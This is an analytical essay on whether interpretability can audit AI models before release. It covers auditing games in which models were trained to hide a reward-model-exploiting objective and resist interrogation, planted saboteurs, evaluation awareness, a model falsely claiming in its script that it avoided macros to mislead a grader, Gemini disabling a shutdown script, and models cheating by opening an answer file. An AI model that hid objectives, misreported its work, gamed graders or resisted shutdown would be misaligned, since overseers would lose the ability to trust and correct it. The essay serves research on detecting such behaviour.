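The usual score can make the remainder look negligible. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compare the damage with what happens when they set the activations to zero:

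share recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction ÷ rise in loss with zeros)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.00 normally, 10.00 with its activations set to zero, and 2.24 with the reconstruction in their place. The share recovered is 1 − (0.24 ÷ 8), or 97%. This is weak evidence that the reconstruction is nearly complete, because a model with its activations set to zero performs so badly that almost any reconstruction would score well by comparison.

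It is more informative to ask how much training computing would produce a model with a loss of 2.24. Loss falls slowly as computing increases. If it is proportional to computing to the power of −0.05, a model that is 12% worse corresponds to this much less computing:

(2.24 ÷ 2.00)<sup>1 ÷ 0.05</sup> = 1.12<sup>20</sup> ≈ 10

With the reconstruction in place, the model predicts text only as well as one trained with about 10% of the computing. Even a loss of 2.07, which would score 99%, would only match a model trained with about half the computing. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI made the same kind of conversion in 2024 for a sparse autoencoder it had trained on GPT-4. With the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with far less computing.

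The conversion compares averages, so it doesn't mean that the autoencoder turns GPT-4 into a particular smaller model. Still, a developer pays for ten times as much computing because the larger model can do things the smaller one can't. If a team's features reproduce only the smaller model's performance, the team may have explained the older, simpler abilities and missed the ones that made the new model worth studying.

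Some of the remainder probably consists of rare features. An autoencoder reduces its error most by learning common topics, so training favors those over rare ones. Heap and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on 100 million tokens, which would contain only about ten examples of a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens. Bigger dictionaries and more text should help with such features. They may not help with computation that doesn't consist of a few active features at a time, because the method is built on the assumption that it does. Nobody knows how much of the remainder is of each kind, so it is hard to say how much of it a team could explain with more effort.

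### When is 90% enough?

An incomplete explanation is very useful for fixing a known fault. Suppose a model keeps putting the wrong date on invoices, and a team has explained 90% of the model. The team can reproduce the fault, trace it through the parts it understands, change something and check whether the dates come out right. If faults are equally likely anywhere in the model, the team will find the cause nine times out of ten. Otherwise, the dates will still be wrong, so the team will know it hasn't finished.

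Ruling out a rare and dangerous behaviour is different because there may be no symptom to trace. If the behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, an explanation that omits it can still match the model on 99.9999% of prompts. But a service that receives 100 million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times daily.

The value of searching the explained part depends on where such a behaviour is likely to be. Suppose the team starts with a 1% suspicion that the model contains a dangerous mechanism. It searches the 90% it understands, would recognise the mechanism if it saw it, and finds nothing. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere, the remaining probability is:

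(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

That is a tenfold improvement. But the methods tend to miss rare things, so a rarely used mechanism is more likely to be in the part they haven't explained. If there was an 80% chance of that, the calculation becomes:

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 0.8%

Explaining nine-tenths of the model has lowered the team's suspicion from 1% to 0.8%. Checking that part more carefully would not lower it further.

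## Can a team answer a specific question before release?

Before release, a developer may only need to know whether a model is hiding something or why it keeps doing something odd. Answering one such question is a much smaller job than explaining nine-tenths of the model, which is what Olah had in mind. Interpretability also competes with other methods for this job, because a team can question the model or search its training data, and an answer from either is just as useful as one from studying its neurons.

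### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a property into a model and another group has to find it without knowing what it is. The first group can then check whether the second is right, which nobody can do in an ordinary audit. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) reports the results of such a game, which Anthropic ran with four human teams.

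The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which score another model's answers during training. These scores have flaws, and a model can learn to exploit them at the user's expense. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the model to have this objective. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

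A model that also acts on preferences held back from one stage of its training has learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and their version exploited preferences they had left out of that stage.

To win, a team had to find the motive that connected the chocolate in an omelette with the missing medical advice. A team that noticed only the chocolate would have found just a symptom. Three of the four teams found the motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

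This doesn't show that the teams needed those tools. Having the same people play again without the tools wouldn't test this, because they would already know the answer. AI agents can start every run with the same knowledge, so most of the evidence about which tools matter comes from tests with agents.

### Where the answer came from

The model had learned to conceal its objective, but researchers could get it to reveal more by taking it out of its usual role. In one method, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In another, it continues a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. With the original model, the first method produced information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and the second did so in 11.4%. At the second rate, a team that drew 20 samples would have a 91% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. But after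 Sheshadri and colleagues trained their replica to resist interrogation, both methods failed almost completely, even though that training had not covered either of them.

Searching the training data could be very quick. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let AI agents search the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that also had data from later stages did worse because they mostly searched the later data, apparently expecting the problem to have started late in training.

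Interpretability's contribution is harder to determine. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one not trained on those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than an indirect way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to rule this out with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which they trained only on general text. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close:

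share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the pair's error is 3, the share explained is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A pair could score well even if its English were false or unreadable. The English stayed readable because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and penalised large departures from that style.

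Agents with this tool could win without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and read the tool's descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help, because they had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

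This is the best evidence that looking inside a model can answer such a question when the training data is unavailable. But the copy that writes the descriptions started with the model's own weights, which had already been trained on the Oxford documents, so reading its descriptions may partly be another way of questioning the model. The researchers also trained the tool on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. A team that didn't know the answer would not have known which layer to choose, and when the researchers used a later one, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

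### How often do AI investigators succeed?

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that in 2025 an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

If the runs were independent and someone could always recognise a correct finding, only four would be needed to reach that level:

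1 − 0.87<sup>4</sup> ≈ 43%

Since Anthropic used many runs, the agents were probably repeating one another's mistakes, or the agent that combined their findings was overlooking correct ones. The 42% may also overstate how well the agents perform, because the researchers had used the same game to develop them.

*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded answers as complete solutions to programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

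The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses and won if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus openings that the model had to continue | 51.6% |
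| Chat, plus conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools examines the internals of the model being studied. All three used a varied set of prompts written by a second AI model, and without those prompts they did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly on the easier models. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When that training was stronger, the tools slightly lowered the success rate. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind raised it by more than about two percentage points.

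Results for individual models can differ usefully from the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. At these rates, 16 more runs with ordinary chat would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, while two runs with the autoencoder would have a 75% chance. Two of the prompting tools did better still, each succeeding in 15 runs.

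Running more attempts takes only computing power, but someone has to sort through the results. Sixteen runs with ten guesses each would leave a team with 160 to check. *AuditBench* gives its grader the right answer, but a team auditing a new model would have to investigate the guesses itself.

Agents also failed to follow up on good evidence. In the model that hard-coded answers, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Better agents may use such evidence better, so these results may understate what interpretability can contribute.

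### A rehearsal of the real audit

Developers usually publish a major model with a system card that reports what the model can do and how they tested it. For the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cards, Anthropic used automated auditing agents to look for behaviour such as scheming and self-preservation. These agents mostly put the model in invented situations and observe what it does.

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind test of a lighter version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared five models and trained three of them to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

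Bowman classified all five models correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if he had tossed a coin for each. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both other models. The agent's own reports and average scores identified only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always identified the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

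This result was encouraging for two hours of work, and it didn't require interpretability. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their goals, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. We can therefore learn little from this test about a model that conceals its aims.

### What interpretability has added before release

The clearest success I can find involves a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and Anthropic wanted to know why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the natural language autoencoder to one of these conversations. Its descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, long before the model wrote any Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that word, and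 the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

The descriptions led the team to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The team searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the hypothesis without their having to explain the whole circuit that determined the response's language.

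Researchers also investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In the test, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

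The second method mattered because the descriptions often contain false details. A description may name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check claims about the text, but they had no similar way to check claims about what the model intended.

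This is a problem for one of the most important questions before release, whether the model treats a test as a test. If it does, its good behaviour in tests may not continue in ordinary use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the description of at least one token indicated that the model was treating the conversation as a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations met this standard, and both were about designing tests. More than 5% of responses met it in ten of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its written output.

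The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected if the measure works. But the percentages depend heavily on the rule for flagging a response. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, checking 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. In a scenario about blackmail, the method also missed cases where the model openly said it suspected a test, because it checked only 50 tokens in responses thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only for comparison.

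Anthropic used several of these methods on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that run a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. According to the descriptions of its activations, the line was a way to mislead a grader. Anyone who read the script could have seen that the line was false, but interpretability added evidence that the model had not simply made a mistake.

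The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic's tools also found features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, explains that Anthropic looked for features that affected the model's output, not just features that were active. A companion page, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

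The card for a later model, Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This could help a developer choose a remedy, because teaching a model that an action is forbidden won't do much if the model already represents it that way. But the developer can't tell from this finding how often the model will take such actions.

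### Seven weeks

According to a 2026 table by the research organisation Epoch AI, the leading model is replaced after a median of about seven weeks. In that time, a hundred people would work about 24,000 hours, enough to examine 8% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL at an hour per neuron. A model usually stays in use after it loses the lead, so a late explanation still has some value, but it can't affect the decision to release the model.

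Some decisions come much sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review that the company ran before making an early version widely available to its staff. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. Staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the card came out on 7 April. A team can't invent a method in 24 hours, so it needs to have tools and questions ready in advance.

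The tools also take time to prepare. A natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the model under study, so a team can't finish one before the model exists. The team could train it on an early version, but the model may change before release. According to Amodei, Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bets that within five to ten years interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI.

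### Do explanations carry over to the next model?

A team would have much less work before each release if it could reuse its earlier findings. Some evidence suggests that it can. Researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6, a much newer model, using the same couplet, whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions of the model's activations already mentioned "rabbit".

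They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the text back into activations. When they used the difference to alter the model, it switched to the new rhyme about half the time. They knew from the earlier work which prompt to use and where to look, which probably saved a lot of searching. But they still had to rerun the experiment, and finding the same plan in both models doesn't show that both form it with the same circuit.

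Findings should carry over more easily between two versions of one model. In their replica of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, which had no hidden objective. One of its features was active when the altered model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. The same feature was active on the invented documents about the Oxford study.

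In the original Llama, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. A team that reused the old label would have had no reason to suspect a hidden objective. So the autoencoder was still useful after further training, but the label needed checking again. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

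A team can also study only what an update changed. *AuditBench* describes work by Minder and colleagues, who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. If an update changed 1% of 12 million features, the team would have 120,000 to examine. Comparison works best when the new model is an adjusted copy of the old one. A model trained from scratch has different neurons, so the team would first have to work out which of its features correspond to those in the old model.

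### Why a planted property may be easier to find

Most of the success rates above come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Minder and colleagues found that narrow extra training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely, with no single change for a comparison to reveal.

Planted behaviours also tend to come with a description. The Oxford study stated the hidden objective in plain English, which gave the agents something to search for and the model a concept that connected its habits. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples. Nobody writes a document describing an accidental fault, so the models trained on examples are probably closer to the real problem. Interpretability helped least on those models.

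Players in an auditing game also have the advantage of knowing there is something to find. If they find nothing, they know they have failed and can keep looking. A team that finds nothing before a release doesn't know whether it missed a problem or there was none, and at some point it has to stop.

Training a model to hide a behaviour can make the game harder than real life, since many accidental faults, such as the Russian replies, are obvious. The most important case for safety is an unplanned fault with no visible symptom. A game can't measure how often teams would find one, because the organisers wouldn't know it was there either.

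## What would an organisation have to commit?

A developer can't wait until seven weeks before a release to start hiring, so it has to set up an interpretability team before it knows which questions will come up. It has to decide how many people it needs and what their goal should be, and researchers disagree strongly about the goal.

### People and money

In mid-2025, Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, most of them in a handful of companies and academic labs. Even if the true number was twice that, the field was small compared with the job of explaining a whole model. The estimated 398 person-years of work for GPT-2 XL would have occupied 150 researchers for more than two and a half years.

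Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic was smaller still, with five people in late 2025, according to Google DeepMind's essay on pragmatic interpretability. They were only part of Anthropic's interpretability staff, but their work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much a few people can do. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on that model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. DeepMind's researchers credit the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to see inside new models.

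Goodfire's fundraising gives some idea of the money involved. The company raised $7 million in August 2024. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that it raised another $50 million in April 2025. Anthropic took part in that second round, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic invested $1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the largest round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion.

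If a person-year costs $500,000, including computing, the 398 person-years for GPT-2 XL would cost $199 million, slightly less than the $207 million Goodfire raised in those three rounds. Goodfire spends its money on other work, though. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for customers who want to monitor or reshape their models, and work on medical models that led to a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

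OpenAI considered buying such a team. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A senior executive proposed paying more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation, according to IT之家. The companies did not reach a deal. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. The proposed price is a better indication of how scarce these teams are than of what it costs to explain a model.

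Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another assessor, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will therefore spend two person-years assessing four claims, such as whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting its safeguards.

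The host has to commit access as well as money. OpenAI's assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and can question the staff responsible. thezvi points out that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### What happens if the team doubles?

Some of the work divides easily. Two people can label different neurons independently, and one group can repeat a published experiment while its authors move on to other work. Cammarata's audit of GPT-2 XL would be a good one to repeat. Ten groups could each judge the same 500 neurons, and their disagreements would show how much his figure of 70% depends on one person's judgement. Building tools also divides fairly well, and other teams can use the tools.

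Other work has to wait for an idea. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021, polysemantic neurons held them up until they and others realised that sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, could help. In May 2023, Olah still described superposition as the challenge his team had to resolve first. One person who knew signal processing might have shortened this delay. If Anthropic had hired 100 people to label neurons in 2022, they would have labelled units that the field was about to abandon, although Cammarata thinks it abandoned them too soon.

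Suppose ten people need 24 months to explain a model, with eight months spent finding a method and 16 applying it. If extra people speed up only the second stage, 20 people will need 16 months, a third less time, and 100 people will need nearly ten months, only 60% less.

Extra people can also speed up the first stage if they try different ideas. If ten small groups each have a 10% chance of finding the method within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%:

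1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

With 20 groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. But this assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently, and researchers tend to follow one another. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that they weren't useful enough to justify the work the whole field had put into them. Twice as many people with the same plan would mostly have reached the same conclusion sooner.

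Ho wants far more investment in the field, but he also says it needs breakthroughs in several areas, including understanding attention and finding circuits in large models. A company that doubles its team should therefore probably look for people with unusual backgrounds before hiring more people to write labels, especially now that AI systems can write so many labels.

An organisation also needs a way to abandon bad ideas. DeepMind's team tries to learn within two weeks whether a new direction shows any promise, and recommends extending an exploration no more than once unless it has produced something testable. Lindsey's team allows more time. In one project on how a model represents its role as an assistant, the researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something useful.

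### Amodei's aim for 2027

In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei wanted a check-up that would work like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing whether a model tended to lie or seek power, and where its defences against misuse were weak. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei allowed five to ten years for a mature version, but worried that this might be too long because AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

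He said that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources too. If they didn't, he warned, Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, particularly in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He also appealed to academics and neuroscientists to work on interpretability, since much of the work does not need huge computing resources. He did not want governments to mandate brain scans of AI models yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require.

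By late November 2026, the published evidence fell well short of his aim. To show that it detects most problems, a company has to know how many there are, which in practice means planting them. In *AuditBench*, tools for examining the models' internals barely helped on the hardest models. Anthropic has used interpretability to explain several real faults, such as the replies in Russian, but somebody had already noticed those faults.

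The aim could still refer to the end of 2027, and Anthropic may have better tools that it has not described. But Anthropic was far from the aim when Amodei wrote. Its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean they had found about 3% or less. A team can detect most problems without finding every concept, but it has to find the concepts involved in those problems, and it can't know beforehand which ones they are.

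### Narrow problems or full understanding?

Amodei's call for more resources leaves open what the extra people should work on. Nanda's team at DeepMind once hoped to reverse engineer networks completely, but in July 2025 he told Wiblin that he no longer expected this. He and his colleagues set out their new approach in late 2025, and he summarised it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

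They gave several reasons for the change. Progress towards full explanations, including their own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still failed to reproduce part of what models compute, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. Models had also begun to work through long, multi-step tasks, which existing methods handle badly. The team's overall impression was that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules, and that nearly all the successes so far had come from the clear structure. This fits Greenblatt's experience with "is" and "was".

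DeepMind's researchers now start with a safety problem, choose a test of progress that they can run on current models, and try the easiest method first. For example, they wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

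Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replied within days, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He compared the narrow approach to debugging with print statements, where each experiment reveals only a little and the overall picture can mislead. A full explanation would be more like a debugger, which immediately shows programmers how many of their assumptions are wrong. He also argued that future AI may look very different from today's, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

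Gao thinks researchers can also measure progress towards full understanding, using tests such as causal scrubbing. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but he sees clear improvement. The circuit Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification had 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, or 1,664 channels in all. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he says a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day. The comparison overstates the improvement, because his team trained its models to be simple. OpenAI called the project "a very ambitious bet" when it announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

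One commenter on Gao's post asked what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all of a large model's details in mind. People might instead answer one question at a time, but to be certain of any answer, they would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model contradicted it. The commenter couldn't see how Gao's goal differed from DeepMind's if Gao would settle for an answer that was only more reliable than before.

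The commenter is right about certainty, but the two goals still lead to different work. A team that wants to explain whole models will spend years on small ones that nobody uses, hoping that each makes the next easier to explain. Gao's next target is a readable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. A team like Nanda's would usually regard a model that small as too artificial to be worth the time. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later forum post, argues that the narrow approach gradually draws researchers away from understanding models. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and if researchers must always beat easier methods that don't, it argues, they will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

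Each side has gained some support since then. Cammarata's essay of October 2026 raised hopes of explaining whole models, although Gao was not especially impressed. In November, Goodfire announced a result much closer to DeepMind's approach. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire's researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, which rewards only success, the models learned to open it almost every time. The researchers then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to penalise cheating during training. Goodfire says this sharply reduced the cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

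The result is useful, and it didn't require a full explanation of anything. But Amodei had warned in 2025 against training important models on the signals that interpretability tools produce. A model might learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect, and its developer would then have lost a way to catch it.

A company that has to decide about a release in seven weeks should follow DeepMind's advice, because full explanations won't be ready by then. Gao's argument matters more for a company that expects to be building much stronger models in ten years. DeepMind's researchers agree that some people should keep trying to explain whole models. They claim only that the next person to join the field would probably do more good on narrower problems.

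### Could the money do more elsewhere?

Some critics think both kinds of interpretability take people away from better safety work. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made this case in August 2023 and defended it the next month in a public debate with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research. The two agreed on more than one might expect (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*). Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also argued in 2025 that the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

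Segerie doubted that researchers could find deception by listing a model's features, because deception might be spread so widely across the model that no single part was deceptive. He preferred to monitor what models do. He was certain that if DeepMind announced it had found a deceptive model, it would not have done so using interpretability alone. He also thought writing a readable system from scratch would be easier than turning a model like GPT-4 into readable code, just as a programmer may find it easier to rewrite a confusing module than to repair it.

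Bushnaq accepted that interpretability was then of practically no use, but said this was normal for a new science, as it had been for early quantum mechanics. Since networks also work on examples they weren't trained on, he expected researchers to find simpler units than neurons. He also doubted that the alternatives would keep working. Monitoring finds signs of deception in current models, but without a theory of why those signs appear, nobody can be sure that a much more intelligent model will show them.

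Segerie's prediction has held up fairly well. Bowman identified three saboteurs in two hours by reading conversations, and the best tools in *AuditBench* were ways of prompting the model. A company should therefore hire someone to read transcripts before it hires an interpretability researcher. But Bushnaq's worry has also gained support, since methods of questioning the auditing-game model stopped working once Sheshadri and colleagues had trained their replica of it to resist. Once a company has people who monitor and question its models, it is worth paying a few more to look inside them, because each group may catch deception the other misses.

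Success could also be dangerous. Segerie pointed out that anyone who could rewrite a leading model as ordinary code could also improve it piece by piece, which might speed up AI development far more than it helped safety. Bushnaq said this was perhaps where they agreed most, and he refused to describe some of his ideas in public because of this risk. An organisation that aims to explain a whole model should therefore decide in advance what it would publish if it succeeded.

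### What the law requires

A company might also fund interpretability because it expects the law to demand explanations. Amodei says that the law prevents opaque AI models from being used in some areas, such as mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. However, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues concluded that AI systems could generally provide the kind of explanation that American law requires from people, without anyone tracing the computations inside them.

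That kind of explanation covers the main factors in a single decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases ended differently. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan to someone who earns $40,000. The bank can run the application again with an income of $50,000, and if the system approves it, income made the difference. The bank can use the same test for race. Doshi-Velez and colleagues saw no need for the explanation to describe the system's internal workings, just as courts don't ask a human loan officer which neurons were active.

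They warned that such explanations may still be "practically onerous". The company has to store the inputs to every decision and choose in advance which factors it may have to explain. It may even have to collect sensitive information, such as people's ages, to check whether a system has inferred it from their shopping. Some inputs are also hard to vary one at a time. To test whether a security camera treats men and women differently, someone needs pictures of faces that differ only in gender. A personal letter read by a language model is similarly hard to vary, so Amodei's concern is more reasonable for language models than for the simpler systems lenders have long used.

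EU law sets a similar standard. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. Both rights concern a decision about one person, and neither requires the developer to understand or explain the model's features or circuits.

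Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argued in 2018 that inscrutability is often an organisation's choice. If a bank keeps no record of the data its system received about an applicant, it can't rerun the application, and studying the model's neurons won't recover the missing data.
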